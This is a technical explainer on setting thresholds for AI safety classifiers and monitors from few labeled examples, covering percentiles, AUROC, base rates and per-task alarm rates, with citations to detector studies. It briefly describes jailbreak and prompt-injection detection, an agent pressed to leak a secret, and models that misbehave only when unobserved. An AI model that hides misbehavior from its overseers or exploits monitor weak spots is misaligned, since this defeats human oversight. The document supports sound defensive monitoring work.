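# Setting safety-classifier thresholds from very few labeled examples

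## What a threshold does and where alignment work gets its thresholds

A safety classifier reads something that an AI system receives or produces and gives it a score. Here, a higher score always means the case looks more suspicious. Some classifiers, called text guards, are language models that read the text of a request. Others, called probes, are small statistical models that read activations, the intermediate values a language model computes as it processes text. Either kind is called a monitor when it runs alongside a system in use.

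A safety system compares a classifier's score with a threshold to decide whether to act. The alarm fires only if the score is strictly above the threshold, so a case that scores exactly at the threshold passes. When the alarm fires, the system may block the request, pass it to a human reviewer, or steer the model, which means altering its activations to change the answer. Steering only when the alarm fires is called conditional steering. Two teams can use the same classifier with different thresholds and end up with quite different safety systems.

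### Error rates and the operating point

A threshold can produce two kinds of error, false alarms on harmless cases and missed harmful cases. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. The detection rate, which many papers call the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful cases that trigger one. Together the two rates form the operating point. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raise either, so a team with a fixed classifier accepts more missed harmful cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

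An invented example makes this concrete. A team has 30 cases that reviewers have labeled, and it used none of them to build its classifier. Such a collection is a calibration set: labeled examples kept for placing the threshold. The scores, in order, are:

- **Harmless (20):** 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.78
- **Harmful (10):** 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.80, 0.86, 0.93

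| Threshold | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases flagged | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.41 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 5% | 90% |

The whole difference comes from one harmless case, the one at 0.78. The team catches three harmful cases if it allows no false alarms in its sample, and nine if it allows one. These rates come from a sample of 30 and may be quite different on future traffic.

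### Sorted scores and percentiles

Counting alarms requires only the order of the scores. Statisticians call a value identified by its rank in a sorted sample an order statistic, such as 0.78, the largest harmless score, or 0.41, the second largest. The counts stay the same as the threshold moves between neighboring scores. Any threshold from 0.41 up to just below 0.48 flags the same ten cases, and the 30 scores allow only 31 outcomes. The choice within a gap can still affect new cases, because a case scoring 0.45 triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.41 but not at 0.47.

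A percentile is a way of naming a rank. The 95th percentile of the harmless scores is the smallest value with at least 95% of them at or below it, which here is the nineteenth score, 0.41. (Some software interpolates between neighbors and returns about 0.43.) A threshold at a chosen percentile is a quantile threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule for detectors of jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse:

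*τ* = *Q*₁₋α { *s*(*x*; *R*) : *x* in *C* }

Here α is the false-positive rate the team will tolerate, *C* is a calibration set of harmless prompts, *s*(*x*; *R*) is the score of prompt *x*, and *Q*₁₋α picks the matching percentile. With α at 5% the rule returns the 95th percentile, and with α at 1% the 99th. Twenty scores are too few for a useful estimate of the 99th percentile. Each score accounts for five percentage points, so the 99th percentile is the largest score, 0.78.

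### Why AUROC chooses no threshold

Papers on detectors usually report a different number first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

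The invented example has 10 × 20 = 200 harmful–harmless pairs. The harmful case at 0.35 outscores 17 harmless ones, the six from 0.48 to 0.74 outscore 19 each, and the top three outscore all 20. The harmful case therefore scores higher in 17 + 114 + 60 = 191 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 191/200 = 0.955. Both rows of the table above come from this classifier, so they have the same AUROC.

AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores. If the team squares every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.41 now catches six harmful cases instead of nine. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) write in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that, for monitors of image classifiers, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't guarantee that it is easy to find. They first searched for the threshold with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the detection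 rate and the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, this method produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every case in the evaluation set.

The gap can be large in practice. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for models that take images as well as text. Against six jailbreak attacks on LLaVA, an open model of this kind, Liang and colleagues measured the following:

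| Attack | AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 79.7% |
| FC-Attack | 0.990 | 47.7% |
| UMK | 0.976 | 22.3% |
| JOOD | 0.967 | 44.3% |
| MML | 0.965 | 0% |

JOOD and MML have nearly the same AUROC, but at the strict threshold the detector catches almost half of the JOOD attacks and none of the MML attacks. UMK has a higher AUROC than JOOD, yet its detection rate at that threshold is half as high. At a looser threshold, the 90th percentile of harmless scores, the same detector reaches an F1 of 0.955 on MML, which implies a detection rate of at least 91%. The MML attacks must therefore score above most harmless inputs but below the few highest. One of those high-scoring harmless inputs, a request for Python code to reproduce a figure, scored above an attack that hid its request in a mirrored image and a scrambled list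 of words.

### Keeping the two jobs apart

Labeled examples can be used to build the score, for instance by training a probe, or to set the threshold. The same examples should not be used for both, because a classifier tends to look better on the examples used to build it than on new ones.

This problem can be severe with linear probes. A probe that reads 4,096 activation values, a common width for mid-sized models, can almost always separate 60 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The harmless training examples then bunch together at low scores, and a threshold set just above them is too low for harmless cases outside the training set.

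Something like this happened in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026). Karne and Balaji trained probes to tell harmful from harmless instructions for kitchen robots, leaving out one task at a time, and set each threshold on harmless instructions from the training tasks. When the left-out task was turning on a stove, one model's probe had a threshold of 0.0009 and flagged 6 of 10 harmless control instructions for that task. Reusing the training examples may not fully explain this, since the new task probably contributed too. Karne and Balaji warn against comparing that probe's rates with the others.

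The remedy is to use separate data. Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish reference data, which shape the score, from calibration data, which set the threshold. Before calibrating on a set of ordinary instructions, they removed every prompt that one detector already held in its reference bank. Measuring the result requires a third set, because a threshold chosen for doing well on a sample will look better on that sample than it really is. Dang and colleagues therefore keep the cases that tune the threshold apart from the cases that test it. With 30 labels, an even three-way split leaves only ten for each purpose, which partly explains why small-sample methods reuse their examples.

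### Where published thresholds come from

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) detects jailbreaks after calibration on 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts, with a new set of jailbreak prompts for each type of attack. The method first finds a direction in the model's activations along which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, then a second direction along which jailbreaks differ from harmful prompts. It scores a new prompt by its similarity to each direction and classifies it as a jailbreak if both scores reach their thresholds. To set each threshold, it runs the calibration prompts back through the detector and picks the value that maximizes Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The method therefore uses the same 90 prompts to choose which layers to read, define the directions and set both thresholds.

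The reported accuracy averages 0.95 across nine attacks and five models. It was measured on prompts outside the calibration set, so the reuse does not inflate it directly, but the reuse does make the effect of sample size hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried 10 to 50 prompts per class on the model Mistral-7B. Against an attack named PAIR, accuracy was 0.55 with 10 prompts, 0.84 with 30 and 0.79 with 50. The F1 at 10 prompts was 0.18, which on a balanced test set would mean catching roughly one attack in ten with almost no false alarms. Against jailbreaks collected from social media, accuracy fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.81 with 50, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Any of these changes could be due to a change in the direction, a change in the threshold or chance in which prompts were drawn, and the results do not include the spread over repeated draws.

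Liang and colleagues separate training from threshold-setting more cleanly. They train their detector on one collection of images and questions, then set the threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on about 100 safe items from a different benchmark. Neither stage uses attack examples. The choice of rule still looks fairly loose. They use the 95th percentile in a simplified variant that thresholds each layer's score separately. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which describes a detector with the same components, uses the highest safe score for a similar test.

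The number of examples used to set thresholds varies widely in other work. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, set a cut-off from 18 completions of one kind and 97 of another. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used 912,000 responses to set the floor for activation capping, which keeps a model's activations within a normal range. Monitors for ordinary chat traffic have relatively many examples. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sets every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from real conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes for AI agents whose thresholds come from a validation split of 6,390 conversations. Its limit on false flags, 1% or 5%, applies to whole sessions because one false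 flag can interrupt a harmless session.

For thresholds that rest on harmless examples, the total matters less than how many examples lie above the cut-off. Multiplying the sample size by the target rate gives a rough count:

| Work | Harmless examples | Target false-positive rate | Examples above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne and Balaji, probes | 40 to 47 | 1% | 0 |
| Karne and Balaji, recalibrated text guards | 71 | 1.4% | 1 |
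| Tehabsim and colleagues, curated prompts | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Liang and colleagues | about 100 | 10% | about 10 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, real-user prompts | about 1,000 | 1% | about 10 |
| Karne | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

When 100 examples score above the threshold, removing one shifts the threshold to a neighboring score that is probably very close, but when only one or none does, a single example determines where the threshold falls. Karne and Balaji acknowledge this and call their probe rates indicative only. For the guards, they also estimated how much the results could change with a new draw of harmful and harmless instructions. One guard let through 85% of the robot runs in which the instruction stated the harm as a fact, with a 95% interval of 5% to 98%.

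### Why labeled examples are scarce

Harmless traffic is usually plentiful, but harmful examples are scarce, especially of the behavior that alignment researchers worry about most. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future in which developers have vast records of good behavior and perhaps one to three verified cases of a model acting against its users. Such cases could be rare because the model was trained well or because it misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. Tyagi and Heimersheim want to prepare for the second possibility.

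Their experiments, which use spam and dishonest answers as stand-ins, put all the scarce examples into training the probe. They hold none back for validation, on the grounds that a team with so few examples would need them all for training. This leaves no harmful examples for setting a threshold, so it has to be set from harmless examples. Doubling the harmful set with model-written spam helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, and some of the generated messages were near copies of one another.

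Harmless examples can also be scarce when a system is deployed in a new setting. A classifier may score ordinary requests differently in a language that was rare in its training data, and before launch a team has no traffic in that language and perhaps no reviewers who read it. Attackers already exploit weak language coverage. For example, one of the nine attacks in the JBShield tests translates the request into Zulu.

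Contrast pairs, which are examples that match in everything except the property of interest, also take work to make. Kutsyk and Zieliński constructed 168 of them for one component of their method. Karne and Balaji had a language model write 75 harmful reasons for robot tasks, each with a harmless counterpart, and only 51 passed their checks.

Human review is slow, requires experts in specialized fields, and still leaves errors. Two annotators judged 200 of the robot instructions, including 40 that both judged, and reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They saw harmful intent in 10% of the instructions written to be harmless. Such disagreements have an outsized effect in a small calibration set because a strict threshold is set by the highest scores among the examples labeled harmless, and a harmful case mislabeled as harmless will tend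 to score high.

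## Choosing the error to control and the examples that count

False positives come only from harmless cases and misses only from harmful ones, so the error a team chooses to limit determines which examples it has to collect. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors this way for monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. A team that wants to cap false positives can therefore set its threshold using only harmless examples, though it needs some harmful ones to find out what the threshold catches.

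### Which error gets the hard limit

In the invented example, a team that must catch all 10 harmful cases needs a threshold below 0.35. A threshold of 0.33 works, but it flags three of the 20 harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 15%. A team that allows one false positive can use 0.41, which misses one harmful case. The first team has 10 examples to check its limit against, while the second has 20.

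Limiting one type of error does not limit the other. A monitor can avoid all misses by always raising an alarm, or avoid all false alarms by never raising one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a result close to the second extreme, from a probe on an AI agent under prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it raised no false alarms but missed all 38 cases in which the attack had succeeded at least once.

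Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set a hard limit on misses and make keeping false alarms low a secondary goal. They build warning systems for drivers and for robots that grasp objects, and they argue that a needless warning may only be an inconvenience while a missed danger can be catastrophic. Limiting misses this way requires every calibration example to be a dangerous situation, and those are expensive to collect.

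Work on AI agents often limits false alarms instead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how much misuse each catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts, on the grounds that whoever runs a monitor can handle only so many false alarms.

Which error to control depends partly on what an alarm does. If it only triggers a second check that uses few resources, a team can tolerate many false positives and may prefer to limit misses. If it blocks a user or halts an agent, false positives are harder to accept. But the team may have too few labels to choose freely. With only three verified cases of misbehavior, it cannot support a strict limit on misses (a later section gives the minimum numbers). It will usually have to limit false positives instead and report the detection rate as an estimate.

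### Costs and the base rate of harm

The false-positive rate does not tell a team how many of its alarms will be real. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. If the base rate is π, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*, then

share of alarms that are real = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

At a threshold of 0.41, nine of the ten alarms in the invented calibration set are real, but a third of that set is harmful. Suppose that only one in 1,000 cases in real traffic is harmful, and that the classifier still flags 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 cases, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and 20 harmless examples are too few to verify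 a rate that low.

People in computer security have called this problem the base-rate fallacy for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret such as a deploy token. A probe read the second agent's activations just before each model call (a request to the model that ends in a reply or a tool call). It caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in, but only 24% of all flagged calls were real leaks. Leaks made up about 2% of all calls in this test, and ordinary use would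 probably have far fewer. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it changes with the share of harmful cases, and benchmarks contain much more misuse than real traffic does.

Some teams weigh the two errors against each other instead of capping one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 on the false-positive rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the miss rate for cyberattack requests. False alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks get a weight of only 2, because an occasional one is acceptable. (That weight affects only the test results, as the validation data contain no such questions.)

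A ratio of 50 to 5 might suggest that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, but these weights apply to rates, not to single events. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, the expected cost per case is

π*M*(1 − *D*) + (1 − π)*AF*

so the weight on the miss rate is π*M* and the weight on the false-positive rate is (1 − π)*A*. With one harmful case in 1,000, a ratio of ten to one in favor of avoiding false positives means that one miss costs as much as about 100 false alarms. A team that writes down its costs therefore has to write down its guess at the base rate too.

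*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a similar rule for deciding whether to release a model after a clean safety test. The evidence required depends on how many times worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay, multiplied by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, the clean test must shift the odds by a factor of 100.

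### The unit on which an alarm counts

A monitor may score every message or action, while the people affected experience alarms per conversation or per task. If each alarm sends one message to a reviewer, the alarm rate per message measures the reviewer's workload. If a single alarm stops the whole task, the relevant measure is the chance that a harmless task sets off at least one alarm.

Suppose a harmless task has *n* steps, each with probability *p* of a false alarm, and the steps are independent. One step passes quietly with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, this gives:

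| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Steps in one task are rarely independent, since an odd topic or writing style can raise every score in a conversation. Gao notes that without independence, the rate per task can lie anywhere from *p* to the smaller of 1 and *np*. It equals *p* when each task has false alarms at either every step or none, and *np* when no task has more than one. For ten steps, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the range is 5% to 50%.

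Raghav measured where one monitor fell in this range. Episodes in which the agent kept the secret had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms had been independent at 5% per call, they would have hit about 69% of these episodes. The actual figure was 59% because the flags clustered. A monitor that halted the agent at every flag would still have stopped most of the episodes in which nothing went wrong.

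One remedy is to divide the 5% limit by the ten steps. The resulting limit of 0.5% per step keeps the rate per task at or below 5%, regardless of how alarms at different steps depend on each other. However, it moves the threshold to the extreme upper end of the harmless scores, where a small sample provides almost no information, and it is stricter than necessary when alarms cluster in the same tasks.

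Calibrating on whole tasks rather than individual steps is usually better. A task sets off an alarm exactly when its highest step score is above the threshold, so the team can record the highest score from each harmless task and use those scores to set the threshold. This method already accounts for any dependence between steps. The calibration tasks should be about as long as the real ones, because a longer task has more chances to produce a high score.

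Suppose the 20 harmless scores in the invented example are for messages from four conversations of five messages each. A threshold of 0.41 flags one of the 20 messages, and therefore one of the four conversations. The false-alarm rate is 5% per message but 25% per conversation. If the team sets its threshold by conversation, it has only four examples to calibrate on instead of 20.

Limits per task also cost detections. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one harmless episode in twenty had a flag, the probe caught 26% of the leaking episodes. (Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off, so the figure may be somewhat flattering.)

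Detection also needs a definition, because an alarm on a harmful task can come too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. They tested this on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. One of their best monitors flagged 93% of the harmful transcripts at the 10% limit, but at best its first flag fell inside that window in only about 50% of them. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves.

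Retries also complicate the counting. Gao's prompt-injection test counts results by security case, and the agent attempts each case ten times. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts can therefore count as both a false alarm and a detection. Gao cautions that the resulting rates do not apply to an agent that tries each task once.

### How many independent examples there are

Reviewers often enlarge a small calibration set by writing a few harmless requests and having a language model reword them. If the 20 harmless cases in the invented example were five paraphrases of each of four templates, the classifier would probably give similar scores to all five versions of a template, and the set might hold little more information than four examples.

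Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between groups. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, all 20 examples count in full, and if ρ is 1, all the examples from one template count as a single example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error, a related correction for benchmark scores, as a sliding scale between the same two extremes.

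Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at about 0.74 for a language model's success on math problems built from templates. With that value, 20 paraphrases of four templates have a design effect of 3.96 and are equivalent to about five independent examples. Doubling the set to ten paraphrases per template raises the equivalent number only to 5.2, so a reviewer's extra time is better spent writing new templates.

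Qiu also measured the effect directly. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, with ten problems per template.

Some shared sources matter much less. For coding tasks grouped by the software repository they came from, Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04, so 20 examples in four groups would be worth about 17 independent ones. ρ also depends on what the team measures. On the same math templates, it fell from 0.74 for success on one attempt to about 0.28 for success within 16 attempts. For a threshold, the relevant correlation is between alarms, which may differ from the correlation between scores. Four templates are too few to estimate either well.

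Kaur adds that the effective sample size is only a heuristic outside variance calculations. It is usually not a whole number, but exact formulas for error rates require a whole number of independent trials. Counting groups is simpler and safer. The team can draw one paraphrase at random from each template and calibrate on those scores, or use the highest score from each template if it prefers to err toward fewer false alarms.

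A dataset can have far more rows than groups. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences. The project counts distinct sentences when it checks sample size and does not evaluate categories that have too few. Similarly, an expert attacker who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count.

Gao followed this rule in a test on web-browsing agents. The harmless calibration data came from 23 independent task templates, but even a 10% limit on false alarms required 29. The monitor therefore abstained, meaning it set no finite threshold. Gao points out that its false-positive rate of zero was no achievement, because it could not raise an alarm.

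### Why the training examples give a threshold that is too optimistic

A classifier performs better on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold that allows 5% false positives on the training examples is likely to allow more in use. A threshold set to limit misses on those examples is also likely to miss more in use, because training raises the scores of the harmful examples.

Raghav reports that a threshold set on the probe's own training episodes flagged 29% of harmless episodes in the test, although it was meant to flag about 5%.

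The classifier also tends to do better on near copies of its training examples than on new cases, so whole groups of related examples, not just individual rows, have to be kept on one side of the split. Some of these groups are easy to miss. Qiu first split the math templates within each difficulty level, but the three levels drew on the same 100 original questions. Between 28 and 37 of the questions in the pilot data turned up again in the held-out data at another level. Qiu had to repeat the split by original question to find out whether this leak mattered. The main results barely changed, so it did little damage there.

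The choice of split mattered more in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which trained probes to detect malicious prompts from 18 datasets. One model's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. Several datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognizing the source, but a large gap remained among datasets that contained both.

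Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found an even larger gap. A classifier scored 100% on a random split in which 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, but 75.5% when the test included three attack types absent from training. Most of that drop probably comes from the new attack types rather than the shared wording, since adding just 24 examples of two of them recovered much of the loss.

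Both experiments measure ranking or accuracy, so they support splitting by source but don't show how far a threshold would shift. A small team with only four templates can't form enough separate groups for training, calibration and testing. It may do better to take a classifier that someone else has trained and use all its labels to set the threshold.

### What to write down before looking at any scores

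Gao asks evaluators to fix eight features of a monitor in advance, including its target, alarm unit, calibration data and costs. Kaur likewise recommends registering the sampling plan and decision criteria before a safety test. Once the scores are visible, it is tempting to pick the unit or the grouping that makes the monitor look best. A team with a small calibration set can manage with a short list:

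- The error that gets the hard limit, the highest rate the team will accept, and how it will report the other error.
- What an alarm does, how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, and a guess at the base rate of harm.
- The unit on which an alarm counts, how many chances to alarm a typical unit has, and what counts as a detection.
- What makes two examples related (a template, an author, a conversation, a source dataset) and how many separate groups there are of each label.
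- Which groups train the classifier, which set the threshold and which test it, with the classifier frozen before calibration begins.
- What the team will do if the examples cannot support the limit.

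## Placing the threshold at the most extreme example or at a quantile

The simplest way to turn a list of scores into a threshold is to sort the scores of one class and pick a rank. An extreme-value threshold is the highest harmless score or the lowest harmful one. A quantile threshold is usually further inside the list. In the invented example, the extreme-value threshold is 0.78, which flags none of the 20 harmless cases, and the quantile threshold is 0.41, which flags one.

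Both counts understate the true false-positive rate, which is above zero at a threshold of 0.78 and probably above 5% at 0.41. The team can work out by how much without knowing anything about the classifier.

### How many future cases fall beyond a given rank

The tail mass of a threshold is the true share of future cases of the calibrated class that fall beyond it. For a threshold set on harmless scores, it is the false-positive rate on new cases. Suppose the threshold is the *r*-th largest of *n* harmless scores, so that *r* = 1 means the maximum. Suppose also that the scores are independent, come from the same distribution as future harmless scores, and contain no ties. The distribution of the tail mass then follows in three steps:

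1. Replace each score with the share of all harmless cases that would score above it. A score at the true 95th percentile becomes 0.05, and a score at the true median becomes 0.5. Whatever distribution the scores follow, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, because exactly 5% of cases have a share below 0.05, exactly 10% have one below 0.10, and so on.
2. High scores have small shares, so the *r*-th largest score has the *r*-th smallest share. That share is the tail mass *T* of the threshold.
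3. *T* is greater than some value *t* only if fewer than *r* of the *n* shares lie below *t*. Each share lies below *t* with probability *t*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution.

Written out, with *C*(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, this gives

P(*T* > *t*) = Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *t*ᵏ (1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *r* − 1

This is the Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* − *r* + 1. Its mean is *r*/(*n* + 1) because the *n* scores divide the score scale into *n* + 1 gaps, each gap holds the same share of future cases on average, and *r* of the gaps lie above the *r*-th largest score.

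For the maximum, the sum shrinks to (1 − *t*)ⁿ. With 20 scores, the average tail mass is 1/21, or 4.8%. Setting (1 − *t*)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *t* = 13.9%, so 95% of all calibration sets of this size would produce a tail mass of at most 13.9%. The same calculation for other ranks and sample sizes gives:

| Harmless examples | Threshold | False-positive rate in the sample | Average true rate | 95% upper bound |
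|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest | 0% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 20 | Largest | 0% | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 20 | Second largest | 5% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 100 | Largest | 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | Sixth largest | 5% | 5.9% | 10.2% |

A team that wants a 5% false-positive rate and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of 20 scores gets nearly twice that rate on average, and exceeds the target in 74% of calibration sets. Using the maximum score instead gives an average just under 5%, but the threshold is still too low in 36% of calibration sets, because all 20 scores fall below the true 95th percentile with probability 0.95²⁰.

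The same law applies to harmful scores. If a team puts its threshold just below the lowest of 10 harmful scores, it misses none of those 10, but it will miss 9.1% of future harmful cases on average, with a 95% upper bound of 25.9%.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues derive the same law in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), where they use it to put error bounds on models that approximate slow engineering simulations. They show that an ordinary sample percentile misses its target by at most 1/(*n* + 1) on average. For example, the 95th percentile of 20 scores misses by 4.5 percentage points on average, close to the limit of 4.8. The threshold from a single calibration set can miss by much more. In their example with 100 calibration cases, thresholds leave at most 10% of future cases beyond them on average, as intended, but about 46%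 of thresholds leave more than 10% and about 10% leave more than 14%. They also simulated 10,000 calibration sets, and the spread of results matched the Beta distribution.

Independence is the most important assumption, since 20 paraphrases of four templates do not behave like 20 independent scores. Ties are less of a problem. If a classifier rounds its scores, several cases can land exactly on the threshold. Because an alarm fires only above the threshold, these ties can only lower the false-positive rate, and the upper bounds in the table still hold. When the threshold is set from harmful scores, it has to sit just below the chosen score for ties to be harmless, because a case that lands exactly on the threshold counts as a miss.

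### High percentiles of small samples are extremes

In a small sample, the 99th percentile is often the same as the highest score, even though it sounds like a more moderate choice. By the definition used so far, the 95th percentile is the maximum in any sample of fewer than 20 examples, and the 99th percentile is the maximum in any sample of fewer than 100.

Most software interpolates between neighboring scores when it computes a percentile. By default, NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, places the percentile at position 1 + (*n* − 1)*p* in the sorted list, where *p* is 0.95 for the 95th percentile. With 10 scores, that is position 9.55, so the result is 45% of the ninth score plus 55% of the tenth, which is the maximum. If the maximum rises by 0.10, the computed 95th percentile rises by 0.055.

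In general, the maximum gets a weight of 1 − α(*n* − 1), where α is the target false-positive rate, or zero if this expression is negative.

| Scores in the sample | Weight on the maximum, 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 5% | 81% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The top three harmless scores in the invented example are 0.36, 0.41 and 0.78. Interpolation gives these percentiles:

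- 90th: 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.365
- 95th: 0.95 × 0.41 + 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.4285
- 99th: 0.19 × 0.41 + 0.81 × 0.78 = 0.710

The 99th percentile lies below the score of 0.78, so it flags 5% of the sample it was computed from, even though a team might choose it to get a 1% false-positive rate. It is also far from any actual harmless score, and it catches only four of the 10 harmful cases, while the interpolated 95th percentile catches nine.

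### Software packages disagree about the percentile

Interpolation can follow several conventions. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017), a post from the statistics software company, counts nine definitions in common packages, following a 1996 survey by the statisticians Hyndman and Fan. Three of them round to a rank or average two neighbors, and six interpolate. The documentation of the statistical language R, the R Project's *Sample Quantiles*, gives the formula for each and names the packages that use some of them. Applied to the 95th percentile of the 20 harmless scores, five of the definitions give:

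| Definition | 95th percentile | Harmful cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest score with at least 95% at or below it | 0.41 | 9 of 10 |
| Default in R | 0.4285 | 9 of 10 |
| Default in SAS | 0.595 | 7 of 10 |
| Recommended by Hyndman and Fan | 0.6505 | 6 of 10 |
| Used by Minitab and SPSS | 0.7615 | 3 of 10 |

Each of these thresholds flags exactly one harmless case in 20. With the same data, classifier and written rule, a team using R could catch nine harmful cases while a team using SPSS caught three, because the two programs calculate quantiles differently by default. NumPy has the same default as R.

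The Beta law explains most of the disagreement. To interpolate, a package has to assign a percentile to each sorted score, but the true percentile is uncertain. The share of future cases at or below the maximum of 20 scores has a mean of 95.2%, a median of about 96.6% and a mode (most likely value) of 100%. Minitab and SPSS use the mean, so they treat the maximum as roughly the 95th percentile. R uses the mode, so it treats the maximum as the 100th percentile and places the 95th well below it. Hyndman and Fan recommended an approximation to the median.

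None of the nine quantile definitions is wrong, but they suit different purposes. R's default sets a low threshold, so it produces more false alarms than its label suggests. If harmless scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the "95th percentile" of 20 scores would have an average false-positive rate of 9.3% in R and exactly 5% in Minitab. A team that cares about the false-positive limit has reason to prefer Minitab's definition, though it would result in six fewer detections in the invented example.

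Interpolated thresholds also depend on the scale of the scores. If the team converts its scores to log-odds, a common alternative to probabilities, takes the 99th percentile with the default method and converts back, it gets 0.722 instead of 0.710. A threshold placed at an actual score doesn't have this problem, since the same example sets the threshold under any conversion that preserves the order of the scores. The simplest report gives the rank, such as "the second largest of 20", along with the threshold.

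### Light and heavy tails

The Beta law describes a threshold's false-positive rate but not where the threshold falls on the score scale. That position determines how many harmful cases the threshold catches, and it depends on how quickly harmless scores thin out at the top. Their distribution has a light tail when very high scores are rare or impossible, and a heavy tail when a few scores can lie far above the rest.

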